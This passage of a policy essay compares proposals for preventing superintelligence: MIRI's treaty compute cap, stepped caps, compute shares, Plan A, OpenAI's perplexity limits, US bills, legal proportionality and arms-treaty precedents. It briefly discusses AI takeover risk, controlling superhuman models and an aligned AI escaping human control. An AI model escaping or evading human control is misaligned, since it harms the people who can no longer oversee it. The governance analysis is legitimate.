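Governments could therefore prevent superintelligence only if they had enough warning to stop raising the cap in time. In the earlier invented example (a best guess of 10^28 FLOP and a standard deviation of 2 orders of magnitude), a threefold step above Grok 4 carries an 11 per cent chance of crossing the dangerous level. Small steps help only if abilities emerge gradually enough for a model just below that level to show signs of what is coming. In that case, a stepped cap answers MIRI's objection fairly well, because each new model is only slightly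 beyond one that people have already studied.

The cap would also have to fall when methods improve. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes recalibrating the compute threshold whenever a model reaches a given level of performance, on a broad set of ordinary capability tests, with less compute than before. The paper rejects evaluations as the main trigger for a pause, because testers can't look for dangers they haven't thought of. Under the recalibration rule, the two Alibaba models that MIRI's Scher compared would have justified a tenfold cut in under eight months, so an agency that followed it might lower the cap more often than raise it.

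A false alarm here means waiting too long before a step, which delays somewhat better models but takes nothing away.

### Slowing research

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, proposes regulating how companies do research instead of the size of their training runs. According to IFP, a think tank, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government in a July 2026 letter to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research. The AI Futures Project responded with *How to pace the US frontier*, which sets out four options and describes them as tentative.

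The simplest narrower rule is a temporary pause, during which companies would use all their computing power to serve outside customers. A longer-lasting version would require them to use, for example, at least 70 per cent of it for customers and at least 25 per cent for safety research, leaving at most 5 per cent for developing stronger models. Officials would struggle to tell safety research from other research, so companies would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the safety share. A company that used that share to improve its models would therefore also help its competitors.

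These shares don't depend on anyone knowing what a model can do, so MIRI's objection doesn't apply to them directly. But they still allow a great deal of computing. Five per cent of Colossus 2, the data centre in Memphis, could perform 2.3 × 10^26 FLOP in ninety days, or 230 times MIRI's cap. The AI Futures Project also concedes that a constant share gains most of its extra time while models are still fairly weak, when the time is least valuable. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* recommends a hard cap on the total computing power a company uses for research and development, and calls this less harmful than six-month pauses in training.

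Another option is to let companies use only older models for AI research, perhaps those that finished training at least nine months earlier. This would slow the feedback loop in which each model helps to build the next. If AI turns out to contribute little to research, the rule would do unusually little harm, because companies would lose little by using older models. It would have a large effect only where progress is dangerously fast. To enforce it, auditors would need to see what the models were doing.

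Anthropic has adopted a much weaker version. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower capability gains in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). In November, he announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. According to Parekh's newsletter post *AI* (2026), Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic is also delaying the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks.

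In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström says he thinks this is hopelessly inadequate. He uses much the same comparison as Scher, a driver in fog near a cliff, and says Amodei is slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour when he ought to stop. Häggström assumes, optimistically, that six more generations of Claude would follow once AI starts improving itself. Six 14-day waits would total twelve weeks, and six 90-day waits would total eighteen months. Under the nine-month rule, the total could be over four years.

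The last option is a limit on risk, which the AI Futures Project considers the best option if governments could carry it out well. Independent assessors with the same access as employees would estimate each company's chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and the government would set a maximum, such as 1 per cent a month. A company could then go faster by making its systems safer. Because the estimates would cover future risks, this option is meant to address MIRI's objection, but it relies on the assessors' judgement about models that don't exist yet.

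The permitted risk is also very high. If three companies each ran a 1 per cent risk every month for seventeen months, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be

1 − 0.99^51 ≈ 40 per cent.

That is the level the authors think the United States might achieve alone while staying ahead of China, compared with 75 per cent at full speed. They estimate that China would catch up about a year after an American halt, so domestic rules could provide a delay of about a year at most. Someone who wants to prevent superintelligence could accept such rules only as a first step toward an international agreement.

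### Plan A or a halt

The AI Futures Project's own international proposal is *AI 2040: Plan A*. The group's *Early US policy priorities for AGI* explains that the name comes from Plans A to D, labels the group had used internally to sort strategies for developing AGI. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group believes that people can't stop superintelligence altogether but can delay it until 2040. Its executive director, Daniel Kokotajlo, argued for the plan on a Lawfare podcast.

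Under Plan A, the United States, China and other countries would let AI development continue slowly, and would allow larger steps when developers could show that those steps were safe. All AI research would be public. Governments could refit chips to run models but not train them. The planned delay is about fourteen years, not much shorter than ControlAI's twenty, so supporters of Plan A and of the MIRI draft disagree more about what should happen before superintelligence arrives than about when it should arrive.

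The main disagreement is about whether AI can help make AI safe. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project thinks people could plausibly control models well beyond today's, including some that are moderately superhuman in certain fields, and use them for safety research. He sees the MIRI draft's research ban as a major drawback because it would slow this work. MIRI's supporters doubt that anyone could trust such models, and add that safety researchers who needed more computing power could ask the international body for it.

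The length of the halt is also in dispute. Scher and colleagues accept that five years might reduce the risk substantially, but they want an agreement that could last for decades because nobody knows how hard the safety problem is. Larsen agrees that decades might be necessary, but he isn't convinced they will be. He worries that a long agreement would collapse, as such agreements often did in the war games his group has run. If he is right, the years before a collapse are too valuable for researchers to go without stronger models to study. MIRI could answer that a collapse would be worse if the countries leaving the agreement started from more advanced models.

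Larsen says that the MIRI draft lacks a good way to end its restrictions. Its defenders reply that the agreement's governing body could approve larger training runs once developers had credible evidence of safety. Larsen answers that this would return the world to Plan A. He has a point, and so do the defenders when they say that a government able to enforce Plan A could enforce a halt with only a few more steps. The two plans need similar inspections, and a country could start with either and switch to the other.

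Their supporters also differ on politics, though not sharply. Larsen suspects a halt would be somewhat harder to achieve, but he concedes it might appeal more to people who dislike technology, since Plan A involves automating much of the economy. Some participants in the debate put great weight on whether a superintelligence controlled by China would be far worse than one controlled by a democracy. Larsen thinks it would be worse but would make concessions to improve the chances of keeping AI under control. Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher in the debate, thinks an AI takeover is easier to avoid than MIRI's supporters believe, so a slow advance looks less reckless to him.

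Plan A handles false alarms better than the MIRI draft does, because a developer with good evidence of safety can proceed. But it is more vulnerable to MIRI's objection, because somebody has to judge a model safe before training it, using evidence from weaker models, and one bad mistake could be permanent. The choice between them depends mostly on how well evidence from one model applies to the next, and scaling laws give only partial guidance on that.

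### Limits relative to people

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, used the company's *People must remain in control of the future* to propose limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. The limits could rise as safety measures improve. Altman added that they could also rise "as human capabilities grow", in a statement quoted in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026).

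The proposal would not prevent superintelligence as MIRI understands it, because companies could build AI smarter than people as long as it wasn't too much smarter. In one respect, though, OpenAI is more cautious than MIRI. MIRI would end its halt once people could build superintelligence safely, but Altman and Brockman would want a limit even then. They argue that even a perfectly aligned AI could escape human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding.

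They suggest perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as the yardstick. A model that typically gives the correct next token a one-in-eight chance has a perplexity of eight, and lower is better. A perplexity limit would be harder to get around with better algorithms and data than a FLOP limit, because those improvements lower a model's perplexity. Perplexity also falls gradually during training, roughly as scaling laws predict, so a developer could plan a run to stop at the limit, which would remove part of MIRI's objection.

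The rest would remain, because nobody knows which perplexity corresponds to a dangerous ability. A perplexity score doesn't compare a model with people either. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledges that the measure is hard to compare between companies and doesn't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. A company could therefore stay within the limit and still make its model much more capable by letting it reason for longer.

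OpenAI wants the test for the first threshold to be whether developers can reliably monitor what a model is doing. Faisal points out that the company named no number, timetable or enforcer. Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on technology and learning, concluded in *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), a short commentary on the post, that the proposal amounts to having no limits. That seems fair for now. Without a number, nobody can estimate how damaging a false alarm would be, and a company that ignored the limits would gain an advantage over those that kept to them.

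### Three bills before Congress

In December 2026, members of the US Congress had three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI models. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations, and let the government block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). None of them would ban superintelligence outright, which Sanders and Casar would do.

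Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the loosest. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the original version, which set audit and incident-reporting requirements that varied with the developer's size. Trahan's revision contains no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a licence before a company releases an advanced model. Under both bills, independent organisations would do the testing.

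MIRI's objection is a serious problem for any rule that applies at release. By then somebody could steal the model, and the company may have been using it for months to build its successor. A false alarm is also expensive at that stage, because the company has already paid for the training. The computing alone for a run like Grok 4's, at 246 million H100-hours, would cost about $490 million at rental prices. The company would recover its money if officials later changed their minds, unless newer models had overtaken it.

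The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would apply earlier. Government evaluators inside the companies would test models before the companies used them, even internally. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions by their models against third parties, which is narrower than Aguirre's liability rules. Most importantly for preventing superintelligence, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, could require companies to follow limits on how fast capabilities grow or on "inputs to the development of frontier models".

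Computing power is such an input, so on a natural reading CAISI could cap training compute at any level or impose the AI Futures Project's 5 per cent share. Hashim and colleagues think it could also in effect ban fully automated AI research. Depending on what officials chose, the draft could be as strict as MIRI's or restrict hardly anything. Officials could at least start with a loose limit and tighten it, which would make a false alarm easier to correct than under a treaty. But as an American law, it couldn't stop developers in other countries.

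Timing is another weakness. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt development almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start. If effective compute grew fifteenfold a year, it would rise about 58-fold in that time.

### The rules side by side

A government could combine several of these rules, such as a cap at the frontier and a nine-month wait before companies use new models for research. The table covers each rule separately, on the assumption that governments or companies enforce it.

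| Rule | What it forbids | What it leaves open | What must be true for it to prevent superintelligence | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | New training runs above 10^24 FLOP | Small runs and the use of existing models | The research ban mostly holds and inspectors find hidden chips | Very high: all harmless models above the cap |
| Conditional treaty | Continuing a run that tests show to be dangerous | Runs of any size with acceptable results | Tests reveal danger before anyone loses control | Low: one paused run |
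| PauseAI's limit | General-purpose models beyond GPT-4 without a guarantee of safety | Narrow AI and weaker models | People can forecast capability and detect violations | Very high: nearly all new general-purpose models |
| Cap that rises in steps | Runs above the current step | Runs as large as today's | Warning signs appear in time, and governments then stop raising the cap | Low: a late step |
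| Shares of computing power | Using more than about 5 per cent to develop stronger models | Slower progress with no upper limit | Governments stop development before it gets too far | Moderate: slower progress |
| Nine-month rule | Using newer models for AI research | Training runs of any size | People and older models can't get there alone | Low if AI adds little to research |
| Plan A | Advances without good evidence of safety | Supervised progress, with superintelligence from about 2040 | The agreement lasts and countries keep extending the delay | Moderate: delay until the evidence is good enough |
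| OpenAI's shared limits | Passing agreed thresholds without safeguards | Superintelligence within the limits | Companies set the first limit below superintelligence and all obey it | Unknown without a number |
| FRONTIER Act | Models that the government blocks as dangerous | Most training, with no binding safety standards | Officials recognise the danger in time | High for one company: a finished model |
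| MONITOR Act | Releasing an advanced model without approval | Training before approval | Nobody loses control of a model before its release | High for one company: a finished model |
| SAFE AI Act | Using models that fail safety standards, or exceeding limits set by CAISI | Whatever CAISI allows | CAISI sets strict limits early and other countries do the same | Depends on the limits, which officials can change |

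## When is a rule that forbids far more than its target justified?

Developers have trained dozens of models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and none is superintelligent, so a cap at that level would so far have blocked only models it wasn't meant to stop. A rule can still be justified when nearly everything it forbids is harmless. Airlines ban knives from the cabin, though almost nobody who packs one means to hijack the plane. But passengers lose very little by giving up a knife for a few hours, and the world would lose a good deal more under a low training cap.

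### Rules that catch too much

In *Playing by the Rules* (1991), the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer describes every rule as a rough generalisation from the purpose behind it. A restaurant might ban dogs because some annoy the customers. The ban is overinclusive because it also keeps out quiet dogs, and underinclusive because it does nothing about other nuisances.

The compute cap is both overinclusive and underinclusive. It would stop a company from training a large translation model, but it would allow a small training run that used the kind of brain-like algorithm Byrnes expects. Scher and colleagues accept that the cap is underinclusive, since they think approaches other than deep learning would probably need far less computing. They rely on the research ban to cover that gap.

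Schauer thinks an overinclusive rule can still be worth following, because officials who could set it aside whenever its purpose seemed not to apply would sometimes judge wrongly. MIRI argues similarly that an official who granted exceptions before training would be guessing, and that one wrong guess could be fatal.

Louis Kaplow's *Rules versus Standards* (1992) compares rules with standards such as "drive at a reasonable speed", which must be interpreted in each case. Rules take more effort to write and standards take more effort to apply, so rules are better suited to situations that come up often. Epoch AI projected only about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, few enough for regulators to study each one. Yet under the MIRI draft, inspectors would examine the many runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP individually, while the few larger ones would be illegal unless they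 had a special exception. Kaplow's reasoning favors the reverse, with a fixed rule for the smaller runs and individual review for the larger ones. The draft's approach makes sense only if a mistake about a large run would be much worse and inspectors couldn't be trusted to avoid it.

### Suitability, necessity and balance

Courts in Germany, and later in many other places, developed a proportionality test for laws that restrict people's rights. The law must have a legitimate aim, be suitable (it helps to achieve the aim) and necessary (no milder measure would work as well), and do enough good to justify the harm. Although the test doesn't bind a draft treaty, it helps to locate the weak point in the case for the cap. The MIRI draft requires Protective Actions and penalties for forbidden research to be proportionate, but it has no such condition for the training limits.

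Preventing human extinction is a legitimate aim. The cap is also a suitable means, since a measure can help without being enough by itself. However, a limit this low would achieve little until methods improved.

Courts can uphold a ban without proof of danger. In *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002), a European Union court upheld a ban on an antibiotic in animal feed, although scientists hadn't established that it made human infections harder to treat. The judges held that authorities may act before the science is settled, but not on a purely hypothetical risk. The risk from training runs well above the frontier would easily meet that standard, but the risk from a new 10^25 FLOP run using old methods might not.

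Necessity is harder to show. The lower cap should be compared with a cap at the size of Grok 4's training run, backed by the same inspections and research ban. If the ban worked, the higher cap would prevent superintelligence about as well, so the lower one would be unnecessary. If the ban failed, the lower cap might gain a few years. It is therefore necessary only if the ban is likely to fail badly and governments would need those years to respond. Even then, a cap that started high and fell as methods improved might work as well, until it became too low for inspectors to enforce.

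Scher and colleagues call their measures "proportionate to the risks". They argue that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction is unacceptable, and that governments already take strict precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely that would kill millions of times fewer people. This is a strong argument for some kind of halt, but it doesn't justify setting the cap 500 times below the frontier, because a cap at the frontier would also remove much of that risk. A fair comparison would weigh only the extra safety from the lower cap against the additional models forgone and the more intrusive searches for chips.

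The draft's exceptions, which now depend on the Director-General's discretion, could make the cap easier to defend. If the Technical Body had to approve specialised models that clearly lacked general abilities, the rule would forbid fewer harmless models and still prevent superintelligence about as well.

### What earlier treaties limited

Governments have accepted strict numerical limits before, and Scher and colleagues cite three arms treaties as precedents. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran is a useful comparison.

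| Agreement | Limit | What the limit applied to | Term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Size and total tonnage of battleships | The weapons themselves | To the end of 1936 or later |
| Threshold Test Ban Treaty, 1974 | Underground nuclear tests of 150 kilotons | A step towards larger weapons | Five years, renewable |
| START, 1991 | 6,000 warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers per side | The weapons themselves | 15 years |
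| Iran deal, 2015 | Uranium enrichment of 3.67 per cent | Material well short of weapons grade | 15 years for this limit |
| MIRI draft | Training runs of 10^24 FLOP | Models well short of superintelligence | Unlimited |

The naval treaty required the great powers to scrap dozens of large warships, and START required the United States and the Soviet Union to phase out more than four thousand warheads each. Scher and colleagues reasonably cite both to show that countries will accept limits below what they already have. But both treaties restricted the dangerous weapons themselves, without a buffer around them, and each side could see what it gained when the other gave up battleships or warheads.

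The test ban is a closer parallel, because a test is only a step towards a weapon. According to Scher and colleagues, the ban was meant to hinder the development of larger "city buster" warheads. But its limit of 150 kilotons was loose. That is about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, and the United States went on to deploy a 1.2-megaton bomb. The two sides also agreed that one or two slight, accidental breaches a year would not count as violations. An AI agreement could treat honest accounting errors the same way, without lowering the cap to leave room for them.

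The limit on Iran's uranium enrichment is the best precedent for a buffer. The isotope that sustains a chain reaction makes up 0.7 per cent of natural uranium, 3 to 5 per cent of the uranium used in most power stations, and typically about 90 per cent of the uranium in weapons. Iran had been enriching to nearly 20 per cent, partly to fuel a reactor that makes medical isotopes. The 2015 nuclear deal capped enrichment at 3.67 per cent, which was below the level Iran had already reached and banned enrichment for that harmless use.

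The negotiators had a good reason to go so low. Physicists measure the effort of enrichment in units of separative work, using the value function

V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x / (1 − x)),

where x is the share of the useful isotope. The work is the total value of the product and the leftovers, minus the value of the starting material. The table assumes that the plant takes natural uranium down to 0.3 per cent and reuses the leftovers from later stages.

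| Enrichment | Share of the work towards 90 per cent already done |
|---|---|
| 0.7 per cent (natural) | 0 |
| 3.67 per cent | 73 per cent |
| 20 per cent | 92 per cent |
| 60 per cent | 98 per cent |

A country with enough 20 per cent enriched uranium for a bomb has less than a third as much enrichment work left as one with enough at 3.67 per cent. The 3.67 per cent cap on Iran's enrichment, together with limits on its centrifuges and stockpiles, gave other governments about a year's warning before Iran could make enough material for a bomb, instead of two or three months. MIRI has a similar worry about automated AI research, which could make the last steps to superintelligence the quickest.

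But the negotiators could calculate their buffer, which nobody can do for AI. The Iran deal also bound only one country, and it let Iran import fuel for the medical reactor, which softened the effect of the wide rule. And the buffer depended on the deal staying in force. The United States withdrew in 2018, and by 2021 Iran was enriching to 60 per cent.

Two other treaties that Scher and colleagues mention support the case for narrower rules. The Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons bans only lasers "specifically designed" to blind people permanently, so armies can keep lasers for other purposes. Scher and colleagues reply that similar wording for AI wouldn't stop anyone from building superintelligence by accident, which is their main worry. The 1963 test ban left out underground explosions because they were hard to detect. By the same reasoning, a training cap should be no lower than inspectors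 can enforce, and 10^24 FLOP is probably too low to enforce.

### Does the restriction end when its reason does?

According to an old legal maxim, a law should lapse when the reason for it no longer applies. A cap meant only to prevent superintelligence should therefore rise if larger training runs turn out to be harmless.

Under Article III of the MIRI draft, the Technical Body proposes changes to the training limits, and the United States and China can each veto them. The Director-General can act alone when "inaction poses a security risk", but such a change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it. In practice, this emergency power can only tighten the limits, since it is hard to imagine a security risk from leaving a cap too low for a month. The cap therefore stays at 10^24 FLOP if either country vetoes raising or lowering it permanently.

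The agreement would have no end date. All members would meet every three years to review it, and any member could recommend amendments, but the Council would not have to adopt them. Scher and colleagues consider it an advantage that short-term pressure could not easily loosen the rules. They acknowledge that overzealous officials might impose restrictions that inconvenience the public for little or no benefit.

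An expiry date would put the burden on those who want to keep the cap, but in a council that needs consensus, either country could end the halt by refusing to renew it.

The draft's suggested conditions for lifting the restrictions include years of success at solving alignment problems (making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend), an established consensus that the methods would work on superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse. These conditions are sensible for allowing superintelligence but much too demanding for raising the cap to 10^25 FLOP, which would require only good evidence that a run of that size won't produce superintelligence. Researchers might get that evidence decades before they know how to align a superintelligence.

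Monitored training runs could help show whether researchers can predict a model's abilities before training it. Researchers could train models with 10^22, 3 × 10^22, 10^23 and 3 × 10^23 FLOP, all using the same approved methods, and use the results to predict how well a model trained with 10^24 FLOP would do at AI research or hacking. They could then train that model and check the prediction. If such predictions were repeatedly accurate, the Technical Body could authorise one supervised run of 3 × 10^24 FLOP and repeat the comparison. Article IV already allows exceptions above the cap for safety evaluations.

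Tests of the dozens of existing models above the cap could also show whether the trend continues there. But Article XIII lets the Technical Body require tests only of models trained or retrained within the new limits, which excludes an unmodified Grok 4. Adding existing models would be an easy improvement. MIRI would still object that tests can miss abilities. That is a good reason to raise the cap in small steps, but it can't be a reason never to raise it if the aim is to prevent only superintelligence.

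The other plans are hardly clearer about when to relax their limits.

| Plan | Who could raise the limit | On what evidence |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | The Technical Body, if neither the United States nor China objects | Tests of new models, with no stated standard |
| Miotti's 2023 treaty | Member countries at a yearly meeting; an agency could lift the ban | Compelling evidence that it could build human-level AI and superintelligence safely |
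| ControlAI's brief | A regulator's board of experts | No stated standard |
| Aguirre's 2025 plan | An international agency | Something like provable safety |

None of these limits expires automatically. The plans that set a standard for relaxing their limit require that powerful AI has become safe, and showing that is harder than showing that a somewhat larger model is still weak.

Part of the difficulty, according to Carlsmith, is that approving the next step ("green-lighting") is harder to organise than simply halting progress ("red-lighting"), because countries may have to share algorithms and other secrets before they can agree that a step is safe. Governments could halt first and decide later how to approve further steps, but he warns that they might need to decide quite soon if the halt doesn't fully stop progress.

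### What people have agreed to

The Future of Life Institute's October 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* sets out the narrow aim of preventing only superintelligence. Its more than 71,000 signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that development will be done "safely and controllably" and there is "strong" public support. The introduction describes superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, and contrasts it with innovative AI tools that could bring health and prosperity.

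In the conference version of their paper, Scher and colleagues present their agreement as one form such a prohibition could take in practice. Aguirre, who heads the institute behind the statement, proposed a cap a thousand times higher. People who signed the statement endorsed the aim that both plans share, but not either cap.

Opinion polls come closer to testing the rule. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) surveyed 2,000 American adults, who read descriptions of two kinds of AI before answering. For the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), 1,007 likely voters chose between pairs of policies in June 2026. One of the policies was a ban on "systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe".

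| Poll | What people judged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bryson Gillette | Superhuman AI, which would "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks" | 64 per cent: never develop it, or only once it is shown to be safe and controllable |
| Bryson Gillette | Expert-level AI, which would "perform as well as skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks" | 56 per cent gave one of the same two answers |
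| AI Policy Institute | Companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control | 82 per cent agreed, 8 per cent disagreed |
| AI Policy Institute | The ban on more powerful systems, or no regulation | 63 per cent for the ban, 17 per cent for no regulation |
| AI Policy Institute | The same ban, or mandatory safety standards | 21 per cent for the ban, 66 per cent for standards |

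Support for stopping superintelligence doesn't extend to stopping everything beyond present models. Most voters preferred such a ban to having no rules, but only about a fifth preferred it to binding standards. MIRI's cap would go further and also forbid most new models that are only as good as today's.

MIRI could fairly object to the choice the question gave voters. The standards it described included guardrails to prevent AI from being used to make bioweapons or from evading human control. If such guardrails existed, there would be little need for a ban. MIRI's case for a ban is that nobody knows how to build them for superintelligence, and voters might have answered differently if they had been told this.

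Poll results depend heavily on small changes in wording. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reported that 64 per cent of respondents in the Bryson Gillette poll supported an "immediate pause" on advanced AI until it is proven safe. But 73 per cent supported slow, heavily regulated development, so many people must have backed both. In September 2026, Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reported strong support for a bill that would both pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. The same month, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

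Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73 per cent of the Americans it surveyed were concerned about a potential threat to human survival, and 86 per cent supported independent safety standards for AI companies. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that more than half of American voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI. None of these questions was about a cap below current models. They also went only to Americans, while the MIRI draft would bind people in many countries that have no vote on its Executive Council.

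### A general halt under a narrower name?

A critic could say that a plan like MIRI's is a general halt to AI progress under a more appealing name. Hardly anyone would defend building a machine that might kill everyone, so "preventing superintelligence" attracts people who would never agree to stop companies from training an ordinary chatbot. Some of the draft's language gives grounds for this suspicion. Scher and colleagues say the draft halts "dangerous" advances, but Article II counts early steps towards superintelligence as dangerous activities, and Article IV forbids models that the drafters don't expect to be dangerous.

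The drafters can reply that they have been open about how much the plan forbids. They use the word "halt", list forgone AI capabilities among the plan's drawbacks, and publish the limits in full. In its post on the thresholds, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) states that the cap is far below frontier models that it doesn't yet consider dangerous. A commenter warned that even the European and Californian thresholds were much higher, and suggested that political feasibility had determined those. MIRI's team answered that it had focused largely on safety.

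This clears them of deception, but it doesn't show that the rule's breadth is justified or that people who support its aim have accepted the rule. Someone who signs a one-sentence statement is unlikely to have read Article IV. Campaigners who want to claim public support for a low cap would have to ask people about it directly and tell them that it would stop new models weaker than the ones they already use.

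The charge is most accurate about how the halt might end. World leaders may want to deal with unemployment and concentration of power before lifting the cap, but those aims, however good, are separate from preventing superintelligence. If a government learned that larger models were nowhere near superintelligence and kept the cap to protect jobs, it would be running a general halt and would need to justify it as one.
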